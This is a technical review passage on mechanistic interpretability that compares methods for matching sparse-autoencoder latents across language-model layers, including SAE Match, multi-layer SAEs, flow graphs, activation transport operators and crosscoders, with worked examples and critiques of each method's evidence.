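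Some latents appeared to combine. In layer 0, one latent was for organisations with "Life" in their name, and another was for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". A broader "Life" latent in layer 1 was active almost every time either of them was, which Balcells and colleagues compare to an OR gate. They also found approximate AND gates, such as a latent for Estonia that was active only when two broader latents for places were both active. However, they identified these gates only by whether the broader latents were necessary, which doesn't show that the Estonia latent is active whenever both of the others are.

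Other latents became more specialised. One in layer 2 responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related latent in layer 4 responded mainly to evidence in court. A lexical latent that came to depend on context in this way would no longer count as lexical.

A latent may seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE dictionary is too small to include it, even though the model still represents it. Balcells and colleagues checked for this by projecting the next layer's SAE reconstruction error onto the missing latent's old decoder direction. They found no sign of the missing latents in the error and suggest that these latents may have split or merged. But the check would also miss a latent that had rotated, so it rules out only the possibility that the missing latents persist in their old directions.

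### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which compares the weights of two SAEs and needs no text. They tested it mainly on Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. Each latent in these SAEs has a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and stays at zero unless its input exceeds that threshold. The method has three steps.

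The first is to fold the thresholds into the weights. Let $w_i$ be a latent's encoder direction, $b_i$ its encoder bias and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Folding replaces them with

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i d_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1.$$

Folding divides each activation by $\theta_i$ and multiplies the corresponding decoder vector by $\theta_i$, so the reconstruction doesn't change. This accounts for differences in scale between layers. The states' norm and the thresholds both grow with depth, but the original decoder vectors have similar lengths at every layer. After folding, a decoder vector's length reflects the size of the latent's typical contribution.

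The second step is to compute the squared distance between the folded weights for every pair of latents. If the original decoder vectors have length 1, the decoder's part of this cost is

$$\|\theta_i d_i - \theta_j d_j\|^2 = \theta_i^2 + \theta_j^2 - 2\,\theta_i\theta_j \cos(d_i, d_j).$$

Latents are compared by the squared distance between their decoder directions, each scaled by the latent's threshold. Two latents with the same direction and thresholds of 2 and 3 have a squared distance of 1. If their directions are orthogonal, it is 13. Balagansky and colleagues added the corresponding distance for the encoders. In a test on layers 19 and 20, the decoder alone worked about as well as both together, while the encoder alone worked poorly.

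The third step finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost, which a standard algorithm can do exactly. Since every assignment uses each latent once, the terms $\theta_i^2$ and $\theta_j^2$ have the same sum however the latents are paired. Minimising the decoder cost therefore means maximising the sum of $\theta_i\theta_j\cos(d_i, d_j)$. Latents with high thresholds influence the result most, while a poor match for a low-threshold latent raises the total cost only slightly.

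To judge the matches, Balagansky and colleagues had a language model compare published descriptions of the two latents in each pair and label the pair "same", "maybe" or "different". Folding increased the proportion of good matches. With folding, almost no pairs were labeled "same" in the early layers, and the share began to rise only after layer 10 of 26. When they matched layers 10, 12 and 20 with all later layers, similarity declined gradually but remained noticeable for about five layers.

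The paper attributes the poor matching in early layers mainly to differences in sparsity. In its SAEs, the average number of active latents per token fluctuates between 59 and 141 across layers 0 to 4. Choosing SAEs with more even sparsity made the matched latents better at approximating the next layer's state. However, the average stays between 68 and 77 from layer 5 to layer 10, so uneven sparsity can't by itself explain why matching remained poor there. The level of sparsity also mattered. Between layers 20 and 21, the approximation was best with about 70 active latents per token.

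Balcells and colleagues found the opposite trend in GPT-2 small, where passing through became rarer in later layers. Rotation could reconcile the two results. If early blocks re-encode tokens in new directions, lexical latents there would match by activation but not by direction. But the studies also used different models and different standards for a match, so testing this explanation would require applying both methods to the same dictionaries.

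The descriptions add another source of error. Balcells and colleagues found a latent for the string "aur" in layer 3 that was automatically misdescribed as "names followed by a country or position". Its correlation with a correctly described latent in layer 4 was 0.998. A judge who saw only the descriptions would probably call these latents different.

Balagansky and colleagues also tested the matches by skipping a layer. They encoded the state before the skipped layer, relabelled each active latent as its match in the next SAE, and decoded with that SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this did little harm to the model's predictions. But encoding and decoding the earlier state with its own SAE, without any matching, worked at least as well, so the test mostly confirms that neighbouring states are similar.

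### Comparing the two criteria directly

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) compare matching by decoder direction with a new method based on activations. They represent a latent by the positions where it is most active, each weighted by its activation. To compare latents from two layers, they take the states at both sets of positions from the same layer and compute how far one weighted set would have to move to become the other. The rotated latent for token A has a distance of zero from its counterpart if both activate with the same relative strength, because both then select the same states.

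For each pair of layers, a language model judged whether each of 100 sampled latents had the same meaning as its match. The table shows the percentage it judged to have the same meaning.

| Model and layers | Activation-based | Decoder cosine | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68 | 66 | 56 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23 | 20 | 22 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 59 | 20 | 17 |
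| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 34 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 35 | 8 | 8 |

In GPT-2, the activation-based method is ahead by only two or three points, which could easily be chance with 100 latents. The large gaps in Gemma-2-2B are harder to apply to the residual stream, because those SAEs describe the outputs of MLP blocks. The residual stream accumulates the outputs of earlier layers, but each MLP output is separate, so there is less reason to expect a direction to carry over from one to the next. The judge also relied on captions written from the tokens that activate each latent, which favours a method that matches latents by activation.

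Cao and colleagues also matched distant layers through a chain of neighbouring ones. Between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, chaining reduced the accuracy of matching by decoder cosine from 20% to 8%. Accumulating errors could explain this drop. If each of the six steps were right 66% of the time, independently of the others, 8% of the chains would be right throughout. In this case, the accumulated errors lowered accuracy more than following gradual rotation raised it.

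Neither criterion tests whether the earlier latent causes the later one to activate. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that many strong causal effects occur between latents whose decoder vectors have low cosine similarity.

### Surviving, splitting and merging

A method's results also depend on whether it allows one latent to have several partners. Suppose two neighbouring layers have three latents each. Regardless of context, the upstream latents activate on "wait" (100 positions in a sample text), "bank" (100 positions) and "shore" (20 positions).

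Downstream, the first latent still responds to "wait". The second responds to "bank" only at the 40 positions where it means a financial institution. The third, a "riverside" latent, responds to the other 60 uses of "bank" and all 20 of "shore". So "wait" has survived, "bank" has split by context, and "shore" has merged with part of "bank".

| Upstream | Downstream | Shared positions | Jaccard | Sufficiency | Necessity |
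|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| bank | financial bank | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| bank | riverside | 60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| shore | riverside | 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

No other pairs share positions. A one-to-one assignment that maximises total Jaccard similarity pairs "wait" with "wait", "bank" with "financial bank" and "shore" with "riverside", totalling 1.65. The alternative, which pairs "bank" with "riverside" and "shore" with "financial bank", totals 1.50. The result looks as if three latents each survived with some change. It hides both the split and the merger, and omits the more similar of the two pairs that involve "bank".

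Many-to-one matching pairs each latent with its most similar counterpart in the other layer, even if another latent has the same counterpart. Matching from the earlier layer to the later one pairs both "bank" and "shore" with "riverside". This shows the merger, but "financial bank" has no match and so seems new. Matching from the later layer to the earlier one pairs both "financial bank" and "riverside" with "bank". This shows the split, but "shore" has no match and so seems to have disappeared. To see the whole pattern, an analyst has to match in both directions or keep every pair above some similarity threshold.

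Sufficiency and necessity help distinguish the cases. If necessity is 1 but sufficiency is low, as for "financial bank", the downstream latent fires on only some of the inputs that activate the upstream one. If sufficiency is 1 but necessity is low, as for "shore", the downstream latent is broader and fires on all of those inputs as well as others.

The choice of threshold also matters. If these rare latents are simply on or off, the correlation between "bank" and "riverside" is about 0.67, and the other two partial matches are lower. At the threshold of 0.95 that Balcells and colleagues used, only "wait" counts as passing through, while two latents count as disappearing and two as new. Yet the downstream latents still respond to every occurrence of "bank" and "shore", so a high rate of disappearance doesn't mean that the model has lost the tokens.

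### One dictionary for every layer

Another approach is to train a single dictionary on all layers, so that each latent keeps the same index across layers and no matching is needed. In 2021, Yun and colleagues learned a sparse dictionary for several layers of the residual stream, using iterative optimisation rather than an autoencoder. According to *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), they found low-level features in shallow layers and high-level patterns in deeper ones.

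In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the states from all layers, treating the state after each layer as a separate training example. The SAE keeps the 32 largest activations for each state. They trained such SAEs mainly on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and left out the token embeddings. Each latent has one encoder direction and one decoder direction for all layers, so the method meets the direction criterion by construction.

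Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they treated each latent's activation on a token as a distribution over layers. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token position $t$ at layer $\ell$, then

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

For a single token, the distribution of a latent's activation over layers has zero variance if the latent is active at only one layer. This variance is compared, as a ratio, with the variance for the same latent over all tokens. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 2 for half of its tokens and only at layer 8 for the other half. The variance is 0 for each token but 9 over all tokens, so the ratio is 0. If the latent were instead equally active at every layer from 2 to 8 on every token, both variances would be 4 and the ratio would be 1.

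The measured ratio was only about 1% to 10%. Most latents were active at several layers when counted over many tokens, but on any one token a latent was often active at only one layer. So a direction can be used throughout the network even if no single token's signal persists along it.

The limit of 32 active latents may make the signals look shorter-lived than they are, because a latent that falls from 32nd to 33rd place counts as inactive even if the state has hardly changed. If a latent represents a whole word, we would also expect some variation between tokens, because the model can recognise a single-token word sooner than one it has to assemble from pieces.

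Over many tokens, a latent's activity was generally spread across more layers in larger models. Lawson and colleagues divided the average variance of a single latent's layers by the variance for all latents together, and the result ranged from 54% to 88%, generally increasing with model size. This fits their finding that states at neighbouring layers are more similar in larger models. However, the proportion of layers at which a latent is active on at least 0.1% of tokens did not increase with model size.

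Rotation could explain why latents don't stay active across layers, so Lawson and colleagues also used the tuned lens to convert each layer's states to the final layer's coordinates. The spread for single tokens increased somewhat, but the overall result stayed the same. However, the tuned lens aligns layers by what they predict, so it may not align the directions that hold the input token.

A shared dictionary could also handle rotation by using a different latent for the same token at each stage. Lawson and colleagues looked for such duplicates by searching for latents with similar decoder directions, and found few. This search would have missed duplicates whose decoder directions were 90 degrees apart. Latents that activate on the same tokens at different layers would be better evidence of duplicates.

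Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, argue that a single shared dictionary may be too rigid to capture what is specific to each layer. They train a separate dictionary for each layer to predict which latents will be active in the next layer. The decoder at one layer predicts the next layer's state, the next layer's encoder converts this prediction into latents, and training reduces the difference between these latents and the ones that are actually active. Training starts at the last layer and works backwards.

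Because each decoder writes in the next layer's coordinates, this method can learn a rotation. In eight models, Kaneko and colleagues found closer correspondence between neighbouring layers than with the earlier methods they tried, which included a shared encoder. They caution that this is partly what they trained for. Training also rewards a dictionary for choosing latents that have a continuation, so the number of matches can't be taken as a neutral estimate of how much persists in the model. (Crosscoders, the subject of a later section, use one activation for all layers but a separate decoder direction for each.)

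### What can imitate survival or splitting

A latent may lack a match in the next layer because the dictionaries differ, even if the model's states have barely changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer and the same data, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared for an MLP block in Pythia-160M, and 30% for one in Llama 3 8B. So 42% agreement between two neighbouring layers on the same test would not be evidence that the model had changed anything between them.

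Training the SAEs for different layers from the same random seed may make latents look more persistent than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team behind Gemma Scope that all of its SAEs started from the same seed, and they conclude that SAE Match's good results probably depend on this. When several dictionaries would describe the states equally well, the shared starting point may lead SAEs at neighbouring layers to learn similar ones. Retraining the SAEs with different seeds and repeating the matching would measure the effect.

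The problem is smaller in some residual-stream dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent had a match, defined as a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, in 75% of the other dictionaries. About half of the latents had a match in nearly every dictionary, and about 10% had one in almost none.

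Many unstable latents respond to surface forms. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents but only 11% of stable ones. Latents for whole words were often stable, while those for word fragments and punctuation were more often unstable. Any count of matches between layers therefore probably underestimates the persistence of fragments in particular. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that matches with the next layer occur mainly among stable latents.

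The unstable latents together span much the same subspace in each dictionary, so they are not just noise. Dictionaries trained with different seeds seem to divide that subspace into different latents. In such cases, comparing whole subspaces between layers would be more informative than looking for a match for each latent.

The matches in SAE Match may improve in later layers partly because the dictionaries there are more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of latents that are unstable across seeds generally decreases with depth in Gemma 2 and GPT-2. The shared seed in Gemma Scope makes it hard to say how much this affects the published results.

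Allowing several partners per latent does not solve the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced many-to-one matching with one-to-one assignment, the sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. But they compared dictionaries from the same layer, so the model could not have split or merged anything between them. The choice of matching method could matter more between layers.

Matching by activation can also make latents appear to survive across layers. Heap and colleagues found lexical latents at every depth of random networks, and two latents that each respond to every "the" will match by activation even if the blocks between them have learned nothing. Matching by direction is more discriminating in one respect, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that few latents from SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 reappeared with another seed.

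Absorption resembles splitting, but in absorption a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". Once the "lion" latent exists, the general one may stop activating on "lion", because the specific latent can represent both the word and its first letter.

Suppose the dictionary at one layer has only the general latent, and the dictionary at the next layer has both the general latent and the "lion" latent. The upstream general latent is active on every "lion", but "lion" is only a small part of what it is active on. The "lion" latent therefore has a necessity of 1 and a low sufficiency, like "financial bank" in the example above, even though the model has not separated anything and its states may be identical at the two layers. The specialised "evidence" latent that Balcells and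 colleagues found could have arisen in the same way.

Comparing dictionaries trained on the same layer would also provide a baseline for this. Any splits between them must come from the dictionaries, so only a higher rate of splits between layers would be evidence that the model separates contexts. It also helps to check whether matched latents do the same thing. For latents matched across seeds in an image model, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many pairs pass a test of their effect on the output, alongside how many have a high decoder cosine.

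## Does a latent in one layer cause its match in the next?

Two latents can match in direction or activation without either affecting the other, because something else in the model may produce both. A more direct test is to remove the earlier latent from the state, run the remaining layers and see whether the later latent still activates.

Balcells and colleagues ran this test on pairs of latents in GPT-2 small that ranged from weakly to strongly similar. They added back the part of the state that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors would not affect the result. Removing the earlier latent had a larger average effect on the later one when the two were more similar, but similarity predicted the size of the effect only weakly. The test can also miss real causes when two earlier latents are each enough to activate a later one, because removing either of them alone changes nothing.

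### Flow graphs

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, look for the source of each latent within a single layer. They start with a latent in the state after the layer, whose decoder direction $d$ has length 1. They compare it with every decoder direction in three other dictionaries, for the previous state ($R$), the layer's MLP output ($M$) and its attention output ($A$), and keep the highest cosine from each:

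$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; d \cdot d_k^{(P)}, \qquad P \in \{R, M, A\}.$$

There are four possible outcomes, with the cut-off between "high" and "low" set separately for each layer.

| Match in the previous state | Match in the MLP or attention output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | carried over |
| high | high | processed by a block |
| low | high | newly created |
| low | low | unexplained |

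Tracing a latent further back means taking its best match in the previous state and repeating the comparison one layer earlier. The resulting chain, with side branches for the MLP and attention latents, is a flow graph. The tracing goes one layer at a time because meanings change too much to compare distant layers directly.

One of Laptev and colleagues' graphs starts from a latent for particle physics at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B. The chain's latents are still about particle physics back to layer 7, where the latent has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP latent but only 0.30 with its match in the previous state, a latent for dark matter. Further back the descriptions become vaguer, and the chain ends at layer 0 with a latent supposedly about neglect or care in families. When they build graphs for steering, they cut a chain wherever the cosine with the previous state falls below 0.5. That rule would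 end this chain at layer 17, where the cosine is 0.48.

Another flow graph starts from a layer-12 latent described as mentions of London. Earlier researchers had found that adding a large multiple of a vector designed to activate this latent made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. The first half of the graph consists of latents related to fashion, which may explain this odd result. But if the London latent got its signal from the embedding of "London" along the direct path, the graph should lead back to the word itself.

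### What each case would mean for a lexical latent

If only the direct path carries a token's signal, no block writes along the signal's direction, and the token's latent should count as carried over at every layer, back to the embedding direction. If a block rewrites the signal along the same direction, the latent should count as processed. If a block re-encodes the token in a new direction, the latent for that direction should count as newly created.

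Real cases may be harder to tell apart. Suppose the previous state represents a token by the vector (1, 0), and each dictionary has a latent for the vector it needs to represent.

| What the MLP block does | MLP output | Token's vector afterwards | $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ | Likely case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | low | carried over |
| Adds a copy | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | processed |
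| Removes half | (−0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 | low | carried over |
| Turns it by 15° | (−0.03, 0.26) | (0.97, 0.26) | 0.97 | 0.13 | carried over |
| Turns it by 90° | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | newly created |

When the block removes half of the vector, its output points in the opposite direction to the vector, with a cosine of −1. The method keeps only the highest cosine, so the latent looks unchanged. A latent that rotates slowly also appears to persist, because it counts as carried over at every small step. A latent that suddenly rotates 90 degrees counts as newly created, even though the model has added no new information about the token.

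The direct path would therefore produce a run of carried-over latents, but finding such a run doesn't prove that the direct path caused it. Comparing the first and last latents in the run would reveal any rotation, and searching for strongly negative cosines would reveal partial erasure.

### Sources of latents at different depths

Laptev and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries from Gemma Scope. They had to train their own dictionaries for the attention outputs, because the public ones are for vectors with a different number of dimensions. They took 250 samples each of web pages, short children's stories, mathematical texts and Python code, and chose five random tokens from each sample. For every latent active on a token, they checked which of its three best matches were also active on that token.

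This check matters because a latent can have the right direction and still not respond. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examined latents whose decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.90 with a true feature, in a controlled setting where the features were known. The share of these latents that never activated when the feature was present was 9% in a well-trained SAE and up to 77% in a degraded one.

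The checks sort the latents into eight groups, one for each combination of active matches. The pattern is unstable in layers 0 to 5, where Laptev and colleagues suggest that many assignments are close to random, and fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. In layers 16 to 25, the share of latents with an active match only in the previous state rises, while the share with one only in the MLP output peaks around layer 18 and then declines. Laptev and colleagues conclude that later layers create fewer new latents and mostly pass on existing ones. The four kinds of text gave similar results, with some differences in the later layers.

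However, the largest group overall consists of latents with no active match, which may reflect stray activations or errors in matching. A latent can also change groups from one token to another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the groups were more even in size and attention matches were much more common, so Laptev and colleagues suspected that their attention dictionaries for Gemma were poor. The changes with depth were similar in both models.

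The late rise in carried-over latents doesn't necessarily mean that information about the input token persists, because the counts cover every active latent, and a prediction of the next token can also pass unchanged from layer 20 to layer 21. A more informative count would include only lexical latents and separate those that respond to the current token from those that predict the next one.

### Removing the earlier latent

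To test whether the matches are causes, Laptev and colleagues examined 13,106 activations of latents at layers 6, 12 and 18, on tokens from 35 web texts. Where a latent had an active match, they subtracted the match's decoder direction, scaled by the match's activation, and checked whether the latent became inactive at the end of the same layer.

Removing the best match switched off the target far more often than removing one chosen at random from the top five. Matches in the previous state had the most influence. A match had a larger effect when it was the only active one. In most cases, the target stayed on until the researchers removed every match.

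There is a simple objection to this test. Let $d_s$ be the earlier latent's decoder direction, $a$ its activation, and $w_t$ the later latent's encoder direction. Subtracting $a\,d_s$ from the previous state changes the later latent's score (its activation before the threshold) through the skip connections by

$$-a\,(d_s \cdot w_t).$$

If $a$ is 10 and the dot product is 0.9, the score falls by 9. A latent with a score of 10 and a threshold of 4 therefore switches off, even if neither block responds to the change. Any other vector with the same dot product would have this effect.

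The dot product tends to be largest for latents with similar decoder directions, which are the pairs the method selects. So geometry alone would predict that the best match does better than a random one from the top five. Geometry accounts for nearly all of the effect for matches in the MLP output, because no other block comes between that output and the state where the target is measured.

The effect is still real, because the component along $d_s$ was keeping the later latent active, as a signal on the direct path should. But the result would be the same whether that component came from the token's embedding or from a block in the previous layer. It also gives no evidence that a block uses the signal.

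Some targets had active matches in both the previous state and the MLP output. When Laptev and colleagues removed the match in the previous state, the target either switched off or stayed on while the MLP match switched off, and the two outcomes were about equally common. Geometry can't explain the second outcome, because the MLP output is a separate vector and its latent can only switch off if the block responds to the removal. Targets that stayed on without either match must have had other sources that the flow graph missed.

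Two further runs could separate the direct path from rewriting. The researcher would first remove the latent from the stream but let the blocks read the original state, then, in a second run, remove it from what the blocks read but leave it in the stream. A lexical latent that depends on the direct path should switch off only in the first run, and one that a block rewrites should weaken in the second. Janiak and colleagues used the same kind of separation to show that attention heads were erasing an earlier output.

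A steering experiment by Laptev and colleagues is weak evidence of rewriting. They tried to stop Gemma-2-2B from writing about physics, and removing the related latents from every layer up to a chosen one worked better than removing them at a single layer. If the skip connections alone carried the topic, removal at one layer should have been enough. But the two interventions also removed different sets of latents, and we would expect removing more of the topic to have a larger effect even without rewriting.

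### Latents near the threshold

Counting how often latents switch off can also exaggerate small effects. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied five pairs of public SAEs for neighbouring layers of Pythia models. These SAEs keep only the 16 or 32 highest-scoring latents for each token. In 74% to 89% of cases, setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next SAE kept. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations, compared with 5% for an SAE that keeps every latent with a positive score.

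This happens because a latent just above the cut-off loses its whole activation when its score falls slightly. When a latent entered or left the selected set, its activation typically changed six to ten times as much as its score. These jumps may have little effect on the model. In a test of subject–verb agreement, Li found that the newly selected latents accounted for only 8% of the intervention's effect on the choice of verb.

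The Gemma Scope SAEs have a fixed threshold for each latent, so whether one latent is active doesn't depend on the other latents' scores. A latent's activation can still drop abruptly to zero, and a latent that falls just below its threshold counts as a successful deactivation, the same as one that has lost its signal completely. Recording the scores before the threshold is applied would distinguish the two cases.

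### When two latents produce a third

A flow graph compares a latent with each possible source separately. Droste and colleagues instead look for pairs of latents that produce a third. In their triples, $s$ is a latent in the previous state, $u$ is one in the MLP output and $t$ is the target in the next state. They rank triples by an interaction score:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t)}.$$

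Here $z_t$ is the target's activation, and each condition means that the named latents are active. Suppose the target's activation has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.1 over all tokens, 1 when $s$ is active, 2 when $u$ is active and 6 when both are. The score is then 3.1. If $s$ alone determines the target's activation, the score is zero.

To test a triple, Droste and colleagues subtract $u$'s contribution to the MLP output at the positions where $s$ and $u$ are both active, then re-encode the resulting state. They call the effect strong if the target's average activation changes by at least two of its standard deviations.

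Of the 262,735 triples tested between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, 38,125 showed strong effects. In 88.0% of these, the target's decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with both $s$ and $u$, and in 62.1% both cosines were below 0.4. However, strong effects were more common when $u$ and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, occurring in 70.2% of those triples compared with 14.5% of all triples.

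The result was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, where the test covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples between layers 21 and 22. Of the 12,139 strong effects, 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7 and 18.9% had both below 0.4.

These figures don't mean that 88% of latents lack a counterpart in the previous layer. For each token, Droste and colleagues keep the triples with the largest values of

$$|z_s \, z_u \, \Delta z_t|,$$

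where $\Delta z_t$ is the difference that the MLP output makes to the target's activation. A lexical latent that passes through unchanged has a $\Delta z_t$ of zero, so no triple containing it would rank highly enough to be kept. A layer could carry over 90% of its latents untouched and still produce the same 88%. The finding is about how the MLP block transforms latents, and it leaves open how many survive.

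The percentage is also a share of triples, and the same target can appear in many triples. A target latent for "wait" may have a near-perfect match in the previous state and also appear in a triple with an unrelated latent for the start of a sentence. If $u$ is not a close match either, that second triple adds to the 88%. The published counts imply that 2,321 of the strong triples, or 6%, have a close match between $s$ and the target but not between $u$ and the target. These look most like cases where a latent survives while the MLP block modifies it.

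No block comes between the MLP output and the target, so removing $u$ changes the target's score by exactly $-z_u\,(d_u \cdot w_t)$, where $z_u$ is the activation of $u$, $d_u$ is its decoder direction, and $w_t$ is the target's encoder direction. The effect can be strong even when the cosine between the two latents' decoder directions is low, either because the target's encoder and decoder directions differ or because a small overlap is enough.

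A small overlap could often be enough to cause a strong effect. The Pythia SAEs keep at most 100 of their 33,024 latents per token, so the average latent is active on about 0.3% of tokens. If its activation is always 10 when active, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.55, and a drop of 1.1, or two standard deviations, counts as strong. An MLP latent with an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.3 would cause a drop of 1.2. Comparing the strong effects with $d_u \cdot w_t$ instead of the decoder cosine would show how many of them the weights could have predicted.

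The main test removes only $u$, so these results don't establish that $s$ contributes to the target. In a smaller test, Droste and colleagues removed $s$ and measured the effect on $u$. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% showed a strong effect. This is better evidence of computation, since the MLP block has to read the state for $u$ to change. A block could also re-encode a token this way, if a lexical latent in the state activates an MLP latent that writes the token's identity in a new direction. To find such cases, one could select triples in which $s$ and the target respond to the same token.

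### How much can a linear map carry forward?

A linear map can follow a signal that has rotated, which cosine matching can't do. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fitted maps that predict the state $k$ layers later at the same position:

$$\hat{x}_{\ell+k} = x_\ell T + b.$$

They then projected the true and predicted states onto the decoder direction of each later-layer latent and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true projection that the prediction explains. For the quarter turn, $T$ would be the rotation and $R^2$ would be 1.

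In Gemma-2-2B, many latents at layer 10 had an $R^2$ above 0.95 when the map started one or four layers earlier. The number fell with distance and was lower for latents in later layers. Szablewski and Masiak show the distribution but do not say what percentage exceeded 0.95. They tested only about 5% of each dictionary, preferring latents that activate on a narrow set of tokens and have large causal effects, so the percentage would not apply to latents in general.

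They do estimate the size of the subspace that takes part in linear transport to layer 10. It has about 2,198 of the model's 2,304 dimensions for a step of one layer, 1,453 for seven layers and 1,291 for ten. These numbers can't stand in for the missing percentage. The formula is

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4},$$

where $\rho_i^2$ measures how well a linear map can predict the $i$-th direction. If every $\rho_i^2$ were only 0.1, $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ would still be 2,304. It measures how evenly predictability is spread over the directions, and says little about how high it is.

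Szablewski and Masiak tested the maps in the model itself by replacing the state at five of 256 positions with the map's prediction. When the map spanned fewer than five layers, this damaged the model's predictions less than 1.2% as much as setting those states to zero. When it spanned ten layers, the figure was 7.1%. The maps therefore preserve much of the information that later layers use, at least when most positions are left unchanged.

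For lexical latents, a high $R^2$ doesn't show whether the signal took the direct path or was rewritten along the way. Suppose an MLP block detects "wait" and writes a new vector for it. A linear map can learn to read "wait" from the old direction and write it along the new one, so its prediction may be accurate even though the real signal went through a nonlinear block. Szablewski and Masiak likewise caution that their maps don't show whether a latent was carried over or is a linear combination of earlier ones.

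A low $R^2$ is ambiguous too, because it covers only tokens where the latent was active. If the projection for "wait" averages 5 and varies slightly with context, a map that always predicts 5 has carried the token's identity perfectly, but its $R^2$ is zero because it explains none of the variation around that average.

This may help explain why two studies of the same model appear to conflict. Laptev and colleagues found more latents passing from state to state in the later layers, while Szablewski and Masiak found less linear transport there. A latent can stay active from one layer to the next while the blocks change how strongly it activates. The first study would count that latent as carried over, but it could have a low $R^2$ in the second.

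For latents at layer 21, the average $R^2$ was lowest when the map started ten layers earlier, and it improved again for maps that started even closer to the input. This may be because some of these latents depend on the current token, which is easier to read from early states than from middle ones. The probes of Rizwan and colleagues identified the input token least accurately in the middle layers, which is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, the improvement should be largest for lexical latents.

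## What do crosscoders show about latents that span layers?

Flow graphs and transport maps connect dictionaries trained separately on each layer. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for several layers, in which each latent has one shared activation and a separate decoder direction for each layer. Researchers have used crosscoders to find many latents that appear in the residual stream at most of a model's layers, usually in directions that change with depth. As with other matches based on activation, a shared latent doesn't show whether a token's signal travelled between the layers.

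### One activation, many decoder directions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. At each token position, the encoder adds up contributions from the states at all the chosen layers, and each layer has its own decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell x_\ell W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = z\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}^\ell + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^\ell.$$

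As in an SAE, row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^\ell$, written $d_i^\ell$, is latent $i$'s decoder vector, here for layer $\ell$. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|.$$

The crosscoder loss differs from the SAE loss in the first section in that it sums over layers and weights each activation in the penalty by the summed lengths of the latent's decoder vectors. If the penalty ignored these lengths, training could avoid it by making the activations tiny and the decoder vectors long.

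Summing the decoder lengths over layers keeps the penalty from favouring latents that span the model. A latent with a decoder vector of length 1 at each of 18 layers has a penalty of $18\lambda z_i$, the same as the total for 18 separate SAEs with one such latent each. Joining the 18 vectors into one long vector and using its length, $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$, would reduce that penalty to less than a quarter. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum so that they could compare losses with ordinary SAEs and still find latents specific to one layer. Sharing a latent across layers still has an advantage, because it leaves more of the limited dictionary for other features.

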